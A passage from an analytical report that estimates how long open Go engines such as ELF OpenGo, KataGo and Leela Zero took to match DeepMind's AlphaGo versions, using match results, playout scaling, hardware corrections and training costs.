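The two estimates may also describe KataGo under different conditions. Gennan guessed that KataGo had used about 1,000 visits a move against Yeonwoo, while AlphaGo Master had used around a million in many of its games. Gennan thought that with a million visits KataGo might be able to give Yeonwoo four or five stones, which would put it at about Master's level.

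### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, again the world's top-ranked player, took a two-stone handicap in a three-game match against KataGo in Seoul and won 2–1.

| Date | Winner | Margin | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo | Resignation | 245 |
| 19 July | Shin | 4.5 points | 290 |
| 21 July | Shin | 11.5 points | 221 |

Shin had five hours for each game, followed by one 30-second overtime period. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds and ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Korean news agency Yonhap. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that KataGo had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. The organisers intended the handicap stones and the extra time to give both sides a roughly equal chance, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*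 (2026), a course on the match.

At the start of the second and third games, computer estimates gave Shin an 18.5-point lead and a 99% chance of winning. The 99% is a misleading forecast because it assumes that both sides will play like an engine from then on. In 2020, moha used KataGo's win rates to estimate that the margin between two equal copies of KataGo has a standard deviation of only about 4.4 points, so an 18.5-point lead is more than four standard deviations. Humans make much larger mistakes. In the first game, Shin's lead began to shrink after move 70 and was gone by move 102.

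Shin changed strategy for the second game and chose the flying dagger, the same complicated corner opening that causes trouble in games between engines. By move 53 it had filled nearly a quarter of the board, which left KataGo less room to catch up. His estimated chance of winning fell to 89% during a fight in the centre, but he held on. In the third game he mostly avoided fighting and built up secure territory.

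Most observers had expected Shin to lose, and one win would have counted as a success, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). It also cites a report in the Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo that KataGo had dominated its earlier two-stone games against professionals. Shin may therefore need a smaller handicap than other professionals, or he may have been lucky. Three games are too few to tell, since the 95% interval for his win rate at two stones runs from 9% to 99%.

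Judging by the margins, KataGo overcame its whole 18.5-point deficit in the first game, and made up about 14 points of its deficit in the second and 7 in the third. These numbers are rough, because a player who is ahead will often give up points to make the win safer, and a program that is behind may take risks that lose it more points.

If two stones made the match even, KataGo's lead over Shin under these conditions was about a stone and a half. That is about 650 Elo points if a stone is worth gennan's 430, or about 1,100 on gennan's curve. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo's best network of 2022 was 655 points above Shin with only 512 playouts a move. By 2026 KataGo had been developed for four more years, and it almost certainly searched far more than 512 playouts in 20 seconds, so their method would give a lead well above 655 points. Either a stone is worth much more than 430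 points at this level or their method overestimates KataGo's lead over people.

The match can't be compared directly with AlphaGo's public matches against professionals, which were played without a handicap. DeepMind said that AlphaGo Master could give AlphaGo Lee three stones, but that comparison was between two programs. AlphaGo's training also didn't particularly prepare it for handicap games, so it might have been able to give fewer stones than KataGo even if the two were equally strong in even games.

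Shin's 2022 rating allows a rough comparison between KataGo and AlphaGo Lee. It was 327 points above Lee Sedol's 2016 rating and 106 above AlphaGo Lee's. If those ratings are comparable, Shin is now at least about as strong as AlphaGo Lee was, and KataGo's lead over Shin is a cautious estimate of its lead over AlphaGo Lee. On gennan's curve, a program a stone and a half above the best human would be as strong as AlphaGo Master, but this deserves little weight because the curve is least reliable at that level. A match in 2026 also can't show when KataGo reached the strength of either AlphaGo version.

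### Ratings on servers where people play

Online servers have rated many engine accounts against human players, but the ratings are least useful for the strongest accounts. KGS has no rank above 9 dan. Tygem and Fox, the two Asian servers where AlphaGo Master played its 60 games, also stop at 9 dan for ordinary accounts. An engine slightly stronger than the best humans can therefore hold the same rank as one far stronger than them.

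OGS, the Online-Go server, uses a numerical rating without such a cap, but the rating still can't measure a bot's strength precisely if the bot wins almost every game. A bot 1,500 points above its opponents should lose about one game in 5,600, so its exact rating would depend mainly on lost connections and other accidents.

Without search, KataGo's strength falls within the human range, where ratings work much better. Wang and colleagues collected the 2022 KGS rankings of three KataGo accounts that played without search, all using a network about 10 Elo points weaker than the best one at the time. They compared these accounts with similarly ranked human players whose European rankings were known.

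| Position on KGS | Player | Position in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | Human | 25 |
| 25 | Human | 6 |
| 26 | Human | 39 |
| 31, 32 and 35 | KataGo without search | – |
| 39 | Human | 16 |
| 40 | Human | 78 |
| 49 | Human | 64 |
| 53 | Human | 10 |
| 54 | Human | 49 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that KataGo without search is roughly as strong as a top-100 European player. The table doesn't support a more precise estimate, because the rank correlation between the two human orderings is only 0.36, and the player ranked 10th in Europe placed below the one ranked 78th.

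They also estimated the strength of the 2022 network without search by starting from ELF's rating and subtracting. ELF's final model is 150 points above the prototype, so its rating is at least 4,395 at 80,000 playouts. An early KataGo network of about the same strength loses 834 points when its search drops from 80,000 playouts to 1,600. The 2022 network without search won 27 of 3,200 games against that KataGo network at 1,600 playouts, which puts it another 823 points lower, at 2,738. That is the level of a weak professional and fits the KGS positions reasonably well.

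The same chain also gives an upper limit on ELF's strength. If KataGo's bare network was no stronger than Europe's top professional, rated 2,979, ELF's prototype was no higher than about 4,490, some 370 points below AlphaGo Master's published rating. The limit is uncertain, since it would rise to about 4,560 if KataGo's bare network deserved the 3,055 that DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero's bare network.

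A bot's KGS ranking can overstate or understate its strength. People often concentrate less online than in a tournament, which makes a bot look stronger than it is. Some secretly use an engine, which inflates human ratings and makes a bot look weaker. Fast time limits favour the bot, especially one that needs almost no time to move.

An engine's name also doesn't reliably indicate the strength of an account running it. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website on research into weaknesses of Go programs, describes a newer program that its developers rated at 3,877 on the professional scale with 32,768 visits a move, about level with the best humans. Its KGS account became one of the top players there and beat several KataGo bots. KataGo at full strength should be much stronger than this program, so those bots were probably running with little or no search.

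Repeat opponents also distort a bot's rating, because its network doesn't change between games and they can keep testing it until they find a mistake it always makes. With an open engine, they can also download the same network and practise at home. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of Wang's co-authors, learned a weakness by studying games played by the program the team had trained to beat KataGo. According to *Human games*, Pelrine then won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits a move, without computer help during play. Pelrine also beat one of the top bots on KGS.

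By the Elo formula, six wins in nine games would put Pelrine 120 points above Leela Zero, although Pelrine is much weaker than that against ordinary opponents. A few players with this knowledge could lower a bot's server rating by hundreds of points. AlphaGo's opponents never had the same opportunity, because Master played its 60 online games within a week and nobody outside DeepMind could practise against a copy.

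## Correcting for hardware, thinking time and network size

ELF OpenGo won its 20 games against professionals with about 80,000 playouts a move on one graphics card. AlphaZero's network has the same number of blocks, but in matches DeepMind gave it a minute a move, in which it could make about 960,000 playouts. Even if the two networks were equally good, AlphaZero would probably have won most games against ELF OpenGo under those conditions. A program's strength depends on its network, machine and time limit, so a claim that an open engine matched AlphaGo should specify all three for both programs.

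### How fast each program searched

| Program | Machine | Network | Playouts per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs across many machines | Two networks of 12 layers | Unpublished |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | Unpublished size | About 17,000 in the teaching tool, machine unknown |
| AlphaGo Zero 40-day | 4 TPUs | 40 blocks | Perhaps 8,000 |
| AlphaZero | 4 TPUs | 20 blocks | 16,000 |
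| ELF prototype against professionals | One V100 | 20 blocks | 1,600 |
| ELF on a home computer, about New Year 2020 | Card not stated | 20 blocks | 100–250 |
| KataGo on a home computer, August 2020 | Two RTX 2080 Ti cards | 40 blocks, extra wide | About 1,700 |

The figure for AlphaGo Zero 40-day is an estimate: half of AlphaZero's speed, because a 40-block network needs twice the computation.

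AlphaGo Lee had 12 times as many chips as AlphaGo Zero, and its networks were much smaller. Even the 20-block version of AlphaGo Zero has about 40 layers, according to Silver and colleagues. AlphaGo Zero 3-day therefore probably used fewer playouts than AlphaGo Lee when it won their match 100–0, and the gap in playing strength would have been even larger on equal hardware.

A TPU in DeepMind's match machine was about 2.5 times as fast as a V100. AlphaZero made 4,000 playouts a second per TPU, and ELF made 1,600 on its V100. Training speeds give the same ratio, since Tian and colleagues report about one move a second for each of their cards and 2.5 for an AlphaGo Zero worker. They also cite a December 2018 benchmark in which one TPU equaled eight V100s, but that test measured how fast the hardware trained an image-recognition network, so 2.5 is the better estimate for Go search.

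There is no good figure for a typical home computer in 2018. The closest is from lightvector's thread, where the user splee99 reported that ELF made 2,000 to 5,000 playouts in 20 seconds. Many people could have run it faster by then. Tian and colleagues expected the RTX 2060, a consumer card, to run about as fast as a V100, because both have special circuits for neural networks.

The 2020 figure comes from wineandgolover's thread, where gennan relayed another user's report of about 100,000 playouts a minute, or roughly 1,700 a second. That is a tenth of AlphaZero's speed, but KataGo was running a much larger network, 384 channels wide instead of 256. By Wu's cost formula, each playout took 4.5 times as much computation as one from a 20-block, 256-channel network. The same two cards could therefore have run that smaller network at about 7,500 playouts a second, nearly half AlphaZero's speed.

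Thinking time changes the number of playouts just as much. DeepMind's rating of 4,858 for AlphaGo Master comes from games at five seconds a move. If Master ran as fast as it did for the teaching tool, it made about 80,000 playouts in that time, the same number as ELF made against the professionals. Master had four to six times as long per move in most of the online games it won 60–0, so it was probably stronger in those games than its published rating suggests.

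### The value of more search

Tian and colleagues measured how much extra search helped ELF's final model by playing it against itself, with one side making twice as many playouts as the other. They tested sizes from 800 to 25,600 playouts. The side with more search won 80–90% of its games as White and 55–75% as Black. The midpoints of those ranges average 75%, which corresponds to a lead of 191 Elo points, close to their figure of about 200 per doubling of playouts.

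Other programs give rates that differ by up to 100 points. If a program gains $D$ points when its search grows from $N_1$ to $N_2$ playouts, the gain per doubling is

$$r=\frac{D}{\log_2(N_2/N_1)}$$

| Network | Playouts | Total gain in Elo | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELF's final model | 800 to 25,600, in separate tests | – | About 200 |
| An early KataGo network | 1,600 to 80,000 | 834 | 148 |
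| A copy of AlphaZero | 800 to 16,000 | 1,040 | 241 |
| AlphaGo Zero 40-day | 1 to about 40,000 | 2,130 | About 140 |

The KataGo figure comes from extending a trend line, not from matches at 80,000 playouts. The AlphaGo Zero figure compares the bare network with the full program at five seconds a move, and it depends on an estimated speed of 8,000 playouts a second. Because it is an average over that whole range, it doesn't show how much strength the last doubling of playouts added.

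These rates apply only to search during a game. Wu's estimate of 300 points per doubling, from the discussion of KataGo's strength in 2020, was for computation spent on training.

### Twelve times as many playouts

AlphaZero's speed of 16,000 positions a second gives 960,000 playouts in a minute. That is 12 times ELF's 80,000, of which a factor of ten comes from the faster machine and a factor of 1.2 from the extra ten seconds. The number of doublings is

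$$\log_2\frac{960{,}000}{80{,}000}=\log_2 12\approx 3.6$$

The extra search is worth about 530 points at KataGo's rate of 148 points per doubling, or about 720 at ELF's rate of 200. If the networks were equally good, AlphaZero would win 95% to 98% of the games. Neither program searched during its opponent's turn in these matches, so the comparison needs no correction for that.

This calculation's weak point is that all 3.6 doublings lie beyond the range researchers have tested. Tian and colleagues stopped at 25,600 playouts, and *Student of Games* (2021), which rated AlphaZero alongside GNU Go and Pachi, used searches of up to 60,000.

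The deepest published test seems to be the one for MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns the rules of a game instead of being given them. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) compared MuZero with AlphaZero at different thinking times. Both kept improving in Go up to ten seconds a move. Since 800 playouts took about 0.1 seconds, ten seconds allowed about 80,000 playouts, the number at which the extrapolation from ELF to AlphaZero begins.

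There are also reasons to expect smaller gains at greater depth. In the ELF experiment, the benefit of doubling Black's search almost vanished at the largest sizes. If it vanished completely while White still won 85%, a doubling would be worth about 127 Elo points averaged over both colours. Tian and colleagues suspected that the 7.5 points White gets for moving second were a serious obstacle for Black, and more search can't rescue a position that is already lost against good play.

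Playing a network against itself could also distort the results, because the larger search covers everything the smaller one does. Tian and colleagues checked this by pairing the prototype with the final model and still found about 200 points per doubling. However, those two networks came from the same project and may share weaknesses. ELF still misplayed some ladders with 6,400 playouts instead of 1,600, so extra search doesn't reliably correct the network's errors.

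Very fast searches also lose some quality. A graphics card runs efficiently only when it evaluates many positions at once, so the program has to choose several positions before it knows the value of the first. To stop all its threads from exploring the same line, it temporarily counts each unfinished playout as a loss, which pushes some of the search into worse moves. Wu warned that more threads usually make an engine weaker if the number of playouts stays the same.

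If each doubling beyond 80,000 playouts were worth only half of KataGo's 148 points, AlphaZero's advantage would be about 265 points and it would win 82% of games. If each doubling were worth 241 points, as it was for the AlphaZero copy, the advantage would be about 860. The range of 530 to 720 points is a reasonable central estimate, but the true figure could fall well outside it.

### Four fair comparisons

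There are at least four reasonable ways to set up a match between an open engine and AlphaGo. The table shows how far ELF would trail AlphaZero in each if their networks were equally good.

| Conditions | What they favor | ELF's deficit in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Equal playouts | Large, slow networks | None |
| Equal time on equal machines | Small networks and software that suits the machine | About none, because both networks have 20 blocks |
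| Each program on its own match hardware | The side with more hardware | 530–720 |
| A home computer against DeepMind's machine, one minute a move | DeepMind's program | 890–1,460 |

The last row uses splee99's speeds, at which ELF would make 6,000 to 15,000 playouts in a minute. AlphaZero would make 64 to 160 times as many.

Tian and colleagues claim that ELF's final model is "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's 20-block networks. This makes sense under the first two conditions but would almost certainly be false under the other two. People who quote it as evidence that ELF had caught up rarely say which conditions they mean.

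Equal playouts are harder to define for AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master. Both programs combined the network's evaluation of a position with the results of fast random games played to the end, while ELF and KataGo evaluate positions without such games. A thousand playouts by AlphaGo Lee therefore involved different work from a thousand by KataGo. DeepMind also never published how many playouts AlphaGo Lee made in a match.

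### How network size upsets equal-playout tests

A simple correction removes the advantage that large networks get from equal playouts. If a network needs $k$ times as much computation per playout as its opponent, its lead at equal time on the same machine should be roughly

$$D_{\text{time}}\approx D_{\text{playouts}}-r\log_2 k$$

where $r$ is the value of a doubling. A 40-block network playing a 20-block one of the same width has $k=2$, so an equal-playout test flatters it by about 150 to 200 points.

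This correction fits the Leela Zero results well. Leela Zero's 40-block network #204 led ELF's final model by about 100 points at equal visits, so at equal time it should have trailed by 50 to 100. In later matches at roughly equal time, its successors #213 and #214 trailed by about 60 points.

KataGo's 40-block network of June 2020 had a more reliable advantage. At equal visits, it was 274 points above the 20-block network from the same date, and it remains about 75 to 125 points ahead after the correction. Its gain over the network of June 2019 falls from 1,011 points to about 810 to 860.

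The bias can also hide an improvement. MuZero slightly surpassed AlphaZero in Go when both made 800 playouts a move, although MuZero used 16 blocks per evaluation and AlphaZero used 20. If the time a playout takes is proportional to the number of blocks, giving both programs equal time would have added about 50 to 60 points to MuZero's lead.

Silver and colleagues found a larger effect when they tested why AlphaGo Zero's network was better than AlphaGo Lee's. They trained several types of network on the same games and played them against one another at five seconds a move. Replacing the separate networks for choosing moves and judging positions with a single one added about 600 Elo points. They attribute part of this gain to the single network's greater efficiency, which would not have shown up in a match at equal playouts.

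### The argument over which comparison is right

Members of the Go forum argued about these conditions in wineandgolover's thread. Gennan thought KataGo might have surpassed AlphaGo if both made millions of playouts a move, but worried that readers would assume this also applied to KataGo on a mediocre laptop with 1,000 playouts. AlphaGo could be the stronger program under those conditions.

Mike Novack argued for giving engines equal real time, because people play Go with clocks. He also objected that one engine's rate of improvement might change sharply just beyond a fixed number of visits, while the other's might not. This is a good reason to test several search sizes, but the objection applies equally to a single time limit. Wu's matches between KataGo and ELF address this problem better, since KataGo kept about the same lead at 1,600 playouts and at several seconds a move.

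Wineandgolover replied that equal time is easier to defend if the hardware is also equivalent, since AlphaGo Lee had used a huge number of TPUs to make up for its weaker network. But they also thought a test of an engine's true strength should let each side use all the hardware its owners have, or give KataGo as much time as it wants. These two proposals could easily produce different winners, because a company with hundreds of graphics cards would benefit from them only under the second.

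The choice depends on what the comparison is for. Equal time on equal machines best tests whether volunteers and outside researchers had reproduced DeepMind's work, because it accounts for both the quality of a network and the computation needed to run it. A home computer is the relevant hardware for Go players who wanted an opponent or teacher of AlphaGo's strength. The actual match hardware is the right choice for judging whether an engine could have beaten the AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol.

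"Equivalent hardware" still has to be defined when one program runs on TPUs and the other on graphics cards. AlphaZero's match machine was equivalent to 10 V100s if one TPU equals 2.5 V100s, or 32 if it equals eight, the benchmark's figure. The difference is about 1.7 doublings, or 250 to 340 Elo points, more than the gap between ELF's prototype and final model.

### Training cost

The computation used to produce a network is separate from the hardware that runs it in a match. Wu compares three training runs.

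| Training run | Hardware | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 5,000 TPUs for several days | 41 TPU-years |
| ELF's final model | 2,000 V100s for 13–14 days | 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo, May–June 2019 | About 27 V100s for 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years |

The AlphaZero figure is uncertain. Silver and colleagues report in their preprint that training for Go took 34 hours on 5,000 TPUs, or about 19 TPU-years. Wu, who cites the later journal version, gives 41 TPU-years, which would mean about three days on the same number of TPUs. TPU-years and GPU-years are also different units. At 2.5 V100s per TPU, AlphaZero used the equivalent of about 50 to 100 GPU-years, so ELF's run was of broadly similar size.

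KataGo's run used about a fiftieth as much computation as ELF's and produced a slightly stronger network. To see where the reduction came from, Wu trained shorter runs, each without one technique.

| Technique | Extra training needed without it |
|---|---|
| Predicting the final score and who owns each point | 65% |
| Letting the network combine information from the whole board | 60% |
| Go-specific inputs, such as ladders, and minor rule optimisations | 55% |
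| Varying the amount of search from move to move | 37% |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 30% |
| Forcing some search of unlikely moves, then removing it from the training targets | 25% |

Multiplied together, these savings reduce the computation needed for training by a factor of about nine. Wu suspects that the true factor is higher, because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. He attributes some of the remaining difference from ELF to engineering.

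KataGo took less computation to train than ELF but reached the same strength later. ELF's prototype beat the professionals in 2018, and KataGo reached the level of ELF's final model only in June 2019. Facebook reached that level first by using thousands of GPUs at once. On KataGo's 27 GPUs, ELF's 74 GPU-years of training would have taken about 2.7 years. KataGo's 1.4 GPU-years show that a small team could have trained such a network quickly once it knew the right techniques, but Wu needed time to find them, and the figure does not include that work.

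The figure of 1.4 GPU-years also applies only to KataGo's strength in June 2019. KataGo's project history lists 28 V100s for the first 14 days of the third run, 36 for the next 24 and 46 for the last 119. That adds up to about 18 GPU-years, 13 times as much as the second run, and the final network was rated about 1,000 points higher. Anyone who uses the lower figure to argue that matching AlphaGo had come to require little compute is assuming that ELF's final model was already as strong as AlphaGo.

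## The lag in months under different definitions

No published work seems to derive the one-to-two-year figure from evidence about playing strength. The closest statements in writing on Go put the lag at about 18 months, roughly the time between the Lee Sedol match and the release of Leela Zero's code.

### Where the figure comes from

*Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) examines how Korean professionals changed their play after AlphaGo. It describes AlphaGo and the open engines as arriving "about 1.5 years apart", counting from the end of the Lee Sedol match on 15 March 2016 to Leela Zero's release on 25 October 2017, which is just over 19 months.

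These dates suit their question of when players could first see an engine's reasoning. AlphaGo's published games showed only its moves, while Leela Zero also showed the alternatives it had considered, with a win probability and expected continuation for each. Shin and colleagues used Leela Zero to evaluate 1.3 million professional moves and found that the first 50 moves of a player's game improved only slightly after AlphaGo's victory but markedly after October 2017.

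Leela Zero had no trained network by then, so it was not as strong as AlphaGo, but none of this requires it to have been.

An essay by Henrik Karlsson repeats the interval, placing the change in human play "18 months after AlphaGo" and linking it to Leela Zero. (The essay dates AlphaGo's win to May 2016, which would make the interval 17 months.) Someone who saw only the 18-month figure could easily mistake it for the time open engines took to catch up.

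*Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (Tanksley and Wunsch, 2019) is about replication itself and gives a timeline of events, but it doesn't calculate a lag. Tanksley and Wunsch point out that Go's only reliable yardstick was top humans, who could no longer compete with AlphaGo.

Chess did have a common benchmark in Stockfish, the strongest conventional engine. AlphaZero beat it with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws. If a draw counts as half a win, that is a lead of only about 50 Elo points, so an open engine level with the same Stockfish would have been close to AlphaZero. Leela Chess Zero, an open project modelled on Leela Zero, won a cup against the best chess engines in February 2019, 14 months after DeepMind's preprint. One cup is a noisy test, and Stockfish had improved in the meantime, but both programs had faced versions of it.

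Writing about language models also often gives lags of one to two years. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* counts 23 months from OpenAI's GPT-3 to OPT-175B, an equally good model that Meta released in May 2022. In 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open models were about a year behind, according to TIME, and that Meta's Llama 3.1 had taken about 16 months to match the first GPT-4. By 2026 the gap was smaller. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at four months overall in May and six to seven months in cybersecurity in October.

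These estimates are easier to check than the Go figure because open and closed language models can take the same tests, while AlphaGo and the open engines have no comparable shared test. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis, takes a score on a shared benchmark, finds the first closed model and the first open model to reach it, and subtracts the dates. This method can still give several lags for one model. A commenter on the analysis calculated that DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model from April 2026, was five months behind some closed models and eight or nine behind others.

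### Lags for each AlphaGo version

The table gives the lag in months from each DeepMind version to three events that could each reasonably count as an open engine catching up. "Argued" means someone has offered evidence that the engine was at least as strong as that version. "Assumed" means the lag is calculated as if the two were equally strong.

| DeepMind version and starting date | ELF's prototype released, 2 May 2018 | ELF's final model announced, 13 February 2019 | KataGo's third run ends, June 2020 |
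|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee, 15 March 2016 | 25.5, argued | 35, argued | 51, argued |
| AlphaGo Master, 4 January 2017 | 16, assumed | 25, assumed | 41, argued |
| AlphaGo Zero 3-day, 18 October 2017 | 6.5, assumed | 16, argued | 32, argued |
| AlphaGo Zero 40-day, 18 October 2017 | 6.5, assumed | 16, assumed | 32, argued |
| AlphaZero, 5 December 2017 | 5, assumed | 14, argued | 30, argued |

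No entry says "shown". That would take games against the AlphaGo version itself, or close results against a shared opponent.

Tian and Zitnick (2018), in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*, describe the goal as a program that could teach itself to play at the level of a professional "or better". Facebook did not claim in May 2018 to have matched AlphaGo. The prototype's 20 wins against professionals are some evidence that it had passed AlphaGo Lee, but very little evidence of how it compared with the stronger versions.

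Tian and colleagues compared ELF's final model only with DeepMind's 20-block networks, so AlphaGo Zero 40-day is best treated as unmatched in February 2019, whatever the subtraction gives. It is unclear whether the final model matched AlphaGo Master, because Master may have been level with AlphaGo Zero 3-day or several hundred points stronger.

For KataGo's third run there are arguments in every row, from Wu and, for AlphaGo Zero 40-day, from a member in wineandgolover's thread.

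Only four of the 15 entries fall between one and two years. Two of these assume equal strength, and the other two depend on the words "arguably comparable" in the ELF paper.

The entries also measure the time to an event, and an engine may have caught up before that event. KataGo gained about 1,000 points in the year to June 2020, so it probably passed some AlphaGo versions long before the run ended.

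### DeepMind's results and DeepMind's papers

Much of the lag from the early matches passed before DeepMind published the AlphaGo Zero paper, when outsiders did not yet have it to copy. The 16 months in AlphaGo Master's row consist of nine and a half months from its online wins to the paper and six and a half from the paper to ELF's release. For AlphaGo Lee, 19 of the 25.5 months came before the paper.

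Master already used the new method. Silver and colleagues describe Master as based on the same algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero, with human games and hand-designed inputs added. By the end of 2016, DeepMind therefore had most of what Facebook later reproduced.

Another possible starting point is April 2017, when the journal received the initial findings. Counting from then, the lag is about 12 to 13 months to ELF's release, 22 to its final model and 38 to the end of KataGo's third run. But the initial findings may not have included the 40-day network, so these figures could be up to six months too long for that network.

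A lag counted from DeepMind's results can be long even if the work was easy to reproduce, because a company could keep its lead for years by not publishing its method.

Tanksley and Wunsch write that replication "really went nowhere" before the AlphaGo Zero paper, and they blame the difficulty of getting the human games that the original AlphaGo had learned from. This explanation seems doubtful. Tian and colleagues cite three groups that had trained neural networks on human games by 2015, and Wu had also done earlier experiments with professional games, according to KataGo's project history. AlphaGo Zero's method was also simpler, which probably helped replicators at least as much as not needing human data.

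The reproduction took even less than the six and a half months that passed between the paper and the release. Tian and Zitnick say that Facebook started "earlier this year", meaning 2018. The project therefore began at least two and a half months after the paper and took at most four months to release a network that beat professionals. Facebook already had its own software platform for this kind of training, so another group might have needed longer.

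Publication delays affect the open engines too, though for ELF's prototype the delay was at most a month. Facebook AI (2019) announced the final model on 13 February 2019, but the training run took only about 16 days and could have finished well before that. If it did, the 16-month lag after the AlphaGo Zero paper includes some time between ELF reaching its final strength and the announcement.

### Who has to catch up

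The lag also depends on which followers are counted. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) models how an ability spreads as training gets cheaper. The largest spenders reach it first, then companies with substantial but smaller budgets, then small groups and individuals. The leaders can stay ahead because the improvements that make the existing ability cheaper to train also let them train something better.

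Go fits this order fairly well. The first three rows below use the strength of ELF's final model as the target. The last row uses a lower target, the level of a strong professional, from Wu's 2020 interview with NetEase.

| Who trained the engine | When they could reach the target | Months after the AlphaGo Zero paper |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, with 2,000 graphics cards | February 2019 | 16 |
| KataGo, with fewer than 30 | June 2019 | 20 |
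| Leela Zero's volunteers, at equal thinking time | Probably autumn 2019 | About 24 |
| One person with one gaming card and a few months | Autumn 2020 | About 36 |

If that target means AlphaGo Lee's level, as Wu suggested, an individual could train a program of that strength about four and a half years after the Lee Sedol match. Someone who only wanted to run such a program could download ELF's prototype after 25.5 months, if it was in fact stronger than AlphaGo Lee.

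Pilz and colleagues leave this shortcut out of their model. They assume that people can use only the models they train themselves, but Facebook gave its network away. Two days after the release, Leela Zero's author, Gian-Carlo Pascutto, reported in the mailing-list thread *Message by Facebook AI group* (Althöfer, 2018) that his project had converted the network to its own format. Leela Zero's users could then run an engine far stronger than any the volunteers had trained.

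The rows aren't independent either. Leela Zero trained partly on games played by Facebook's ELF networks, and its volunteers would probably have needed more than 24 months without those games. KataGo's 20 months include the time Wu spent finding better training techniques, so its position in the table reflects research as well as budget.

### From rating error to months

Even with the starting date, the follower and the playing conditions fixed, nobody knows exactly how strong each AlphaGo version was on the open engines' scale. An error in that strength becomes an error in the date when an engine passed it. If the strength is uncertain by $\pm\varepsilon$ Elo points and the engine was gaining $g$ points a month at the time, the date is uncertain by about

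$$\pm\,\Delta t \approx \frac{\varepsilon}{g}$$

The same rating error therefore changes the lag by many more months when an engine has nearly stopped improving than when it is improving quickly. No source converts rating errors into months, so the figures below are this report's own calculations. The gains for KataGo come from the ratings its developers calculated in a single pool of networks, and the gain for ELF is the difference in rating between its two models.

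| Period | Gain in Elo | Gain per month | Date error for ±36 points | Date error for ±200 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo's third run, days 15.5 to 38.5 | 334 | About 435 | ±2.5 days | ±2 weeks |
| KataGo, June 2019 to June 2020 | 1,011 | 84 | ±2 weeks | ±2.4 months |
| ELF, prototype to final model | 150 | 16 | ±2 months | ±1 year |
| KataGo's third run, days 117 to 145.5 | 3 | 3 | ±11 months | ±5 years |

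Wu reports an error of 36 points for a 400-game match between KataGo and ELF. The 200-point error is more realistic for AlphaGo, since the two readings of AlphaGo Zero 3-day's rating differ by almost 400 points.

The lag for AlphaGo Zero 3-day is especially uncertain because ELF improved slowly. The lag was 6.5 months if ELF's prototype was already as strong as AlphaGo Zero 3-day, or 16 months if matching it required the final model's extra 150 points. That 150-point gain is less than half the difference between the two graph readings, and ELF gained about 200 points from one doubling of its playouts. Allowing ELF twice as much search could therefore make the date of equality nine months earlier without changing the network.

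The eleven-month error in the last row of the table isn't believable. It is longer than KataGo's entire third run, and the formula gives it only if we assume that the engine would keep gaining three points a month. KataGo actually gained 229 points over the next 11.5 training days. Its developers attribute this jump mainly to lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network.

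On a plateau it's better to read the dates from the rating curve. Suppose an AlphaGo version belonged at 1,690 on KataGo's scale, give or take 36 points. KataGo's 40-block network reached 1,654 on about day 108 and 1,726 on about day 147, so the matching date would be uncertain across a range of about 39 training days. On the steep part of the curve, the same error around a rating of 1,100 would span only about four days, from day 21 to day 25.

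The date of a match near the plateau also depends partly on when the developers lowered the learning rate. If they had lowered it earlier, KataGo would have passed 1,726 earlier, but its final strength might have been lower.

The same ratings give a rough date for when open engines matched AlphaGo Zero 40-day. KataGo's June 2019 network is rated at 908 points and beat ELF's final model by 69 points at equal playouts, which puts ELF at about 840. The 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero was about 300 to 700 points stronger than the 3-day version. If Tian and colleagues are right that ELF was about equal to the 3-day version, the 40-day version would have between 1,140 and 1,540 points on KataGo's scale.

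KataGo's 20-block networks are the fairest to use here because they need about as much computation per playout as ELF's. They reached 1,140 points on about day 25 of the run and 1,540 on about day 121. The run began in December 2019 and had some pauses, so those days fall somewhere between late December 2019 and late May 2020. The lag from the AlphaGo Zero paper is therefore roughly 26 to 31 months, slightly less than the 32 months in the table.

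This estimate assumes that a rating point between two KataGo networks represents the same difference in strength as a point on DeepMind's scale. If KataGo would have gained less against AlphaGo than it did against its own earlier networks, it passed the 40-day version later than estimated, possibly after the run ended.

The range also depends on the assumed strength of ELF's final model. If that model was 100 points weaker than AlphaGo Zero 3-day, the early end of the range moves only about eight training days later, from day 25 to day 33. The late end moves 35 training days later, to the last day of the run, because the 20-block networks were improving slowly by then.
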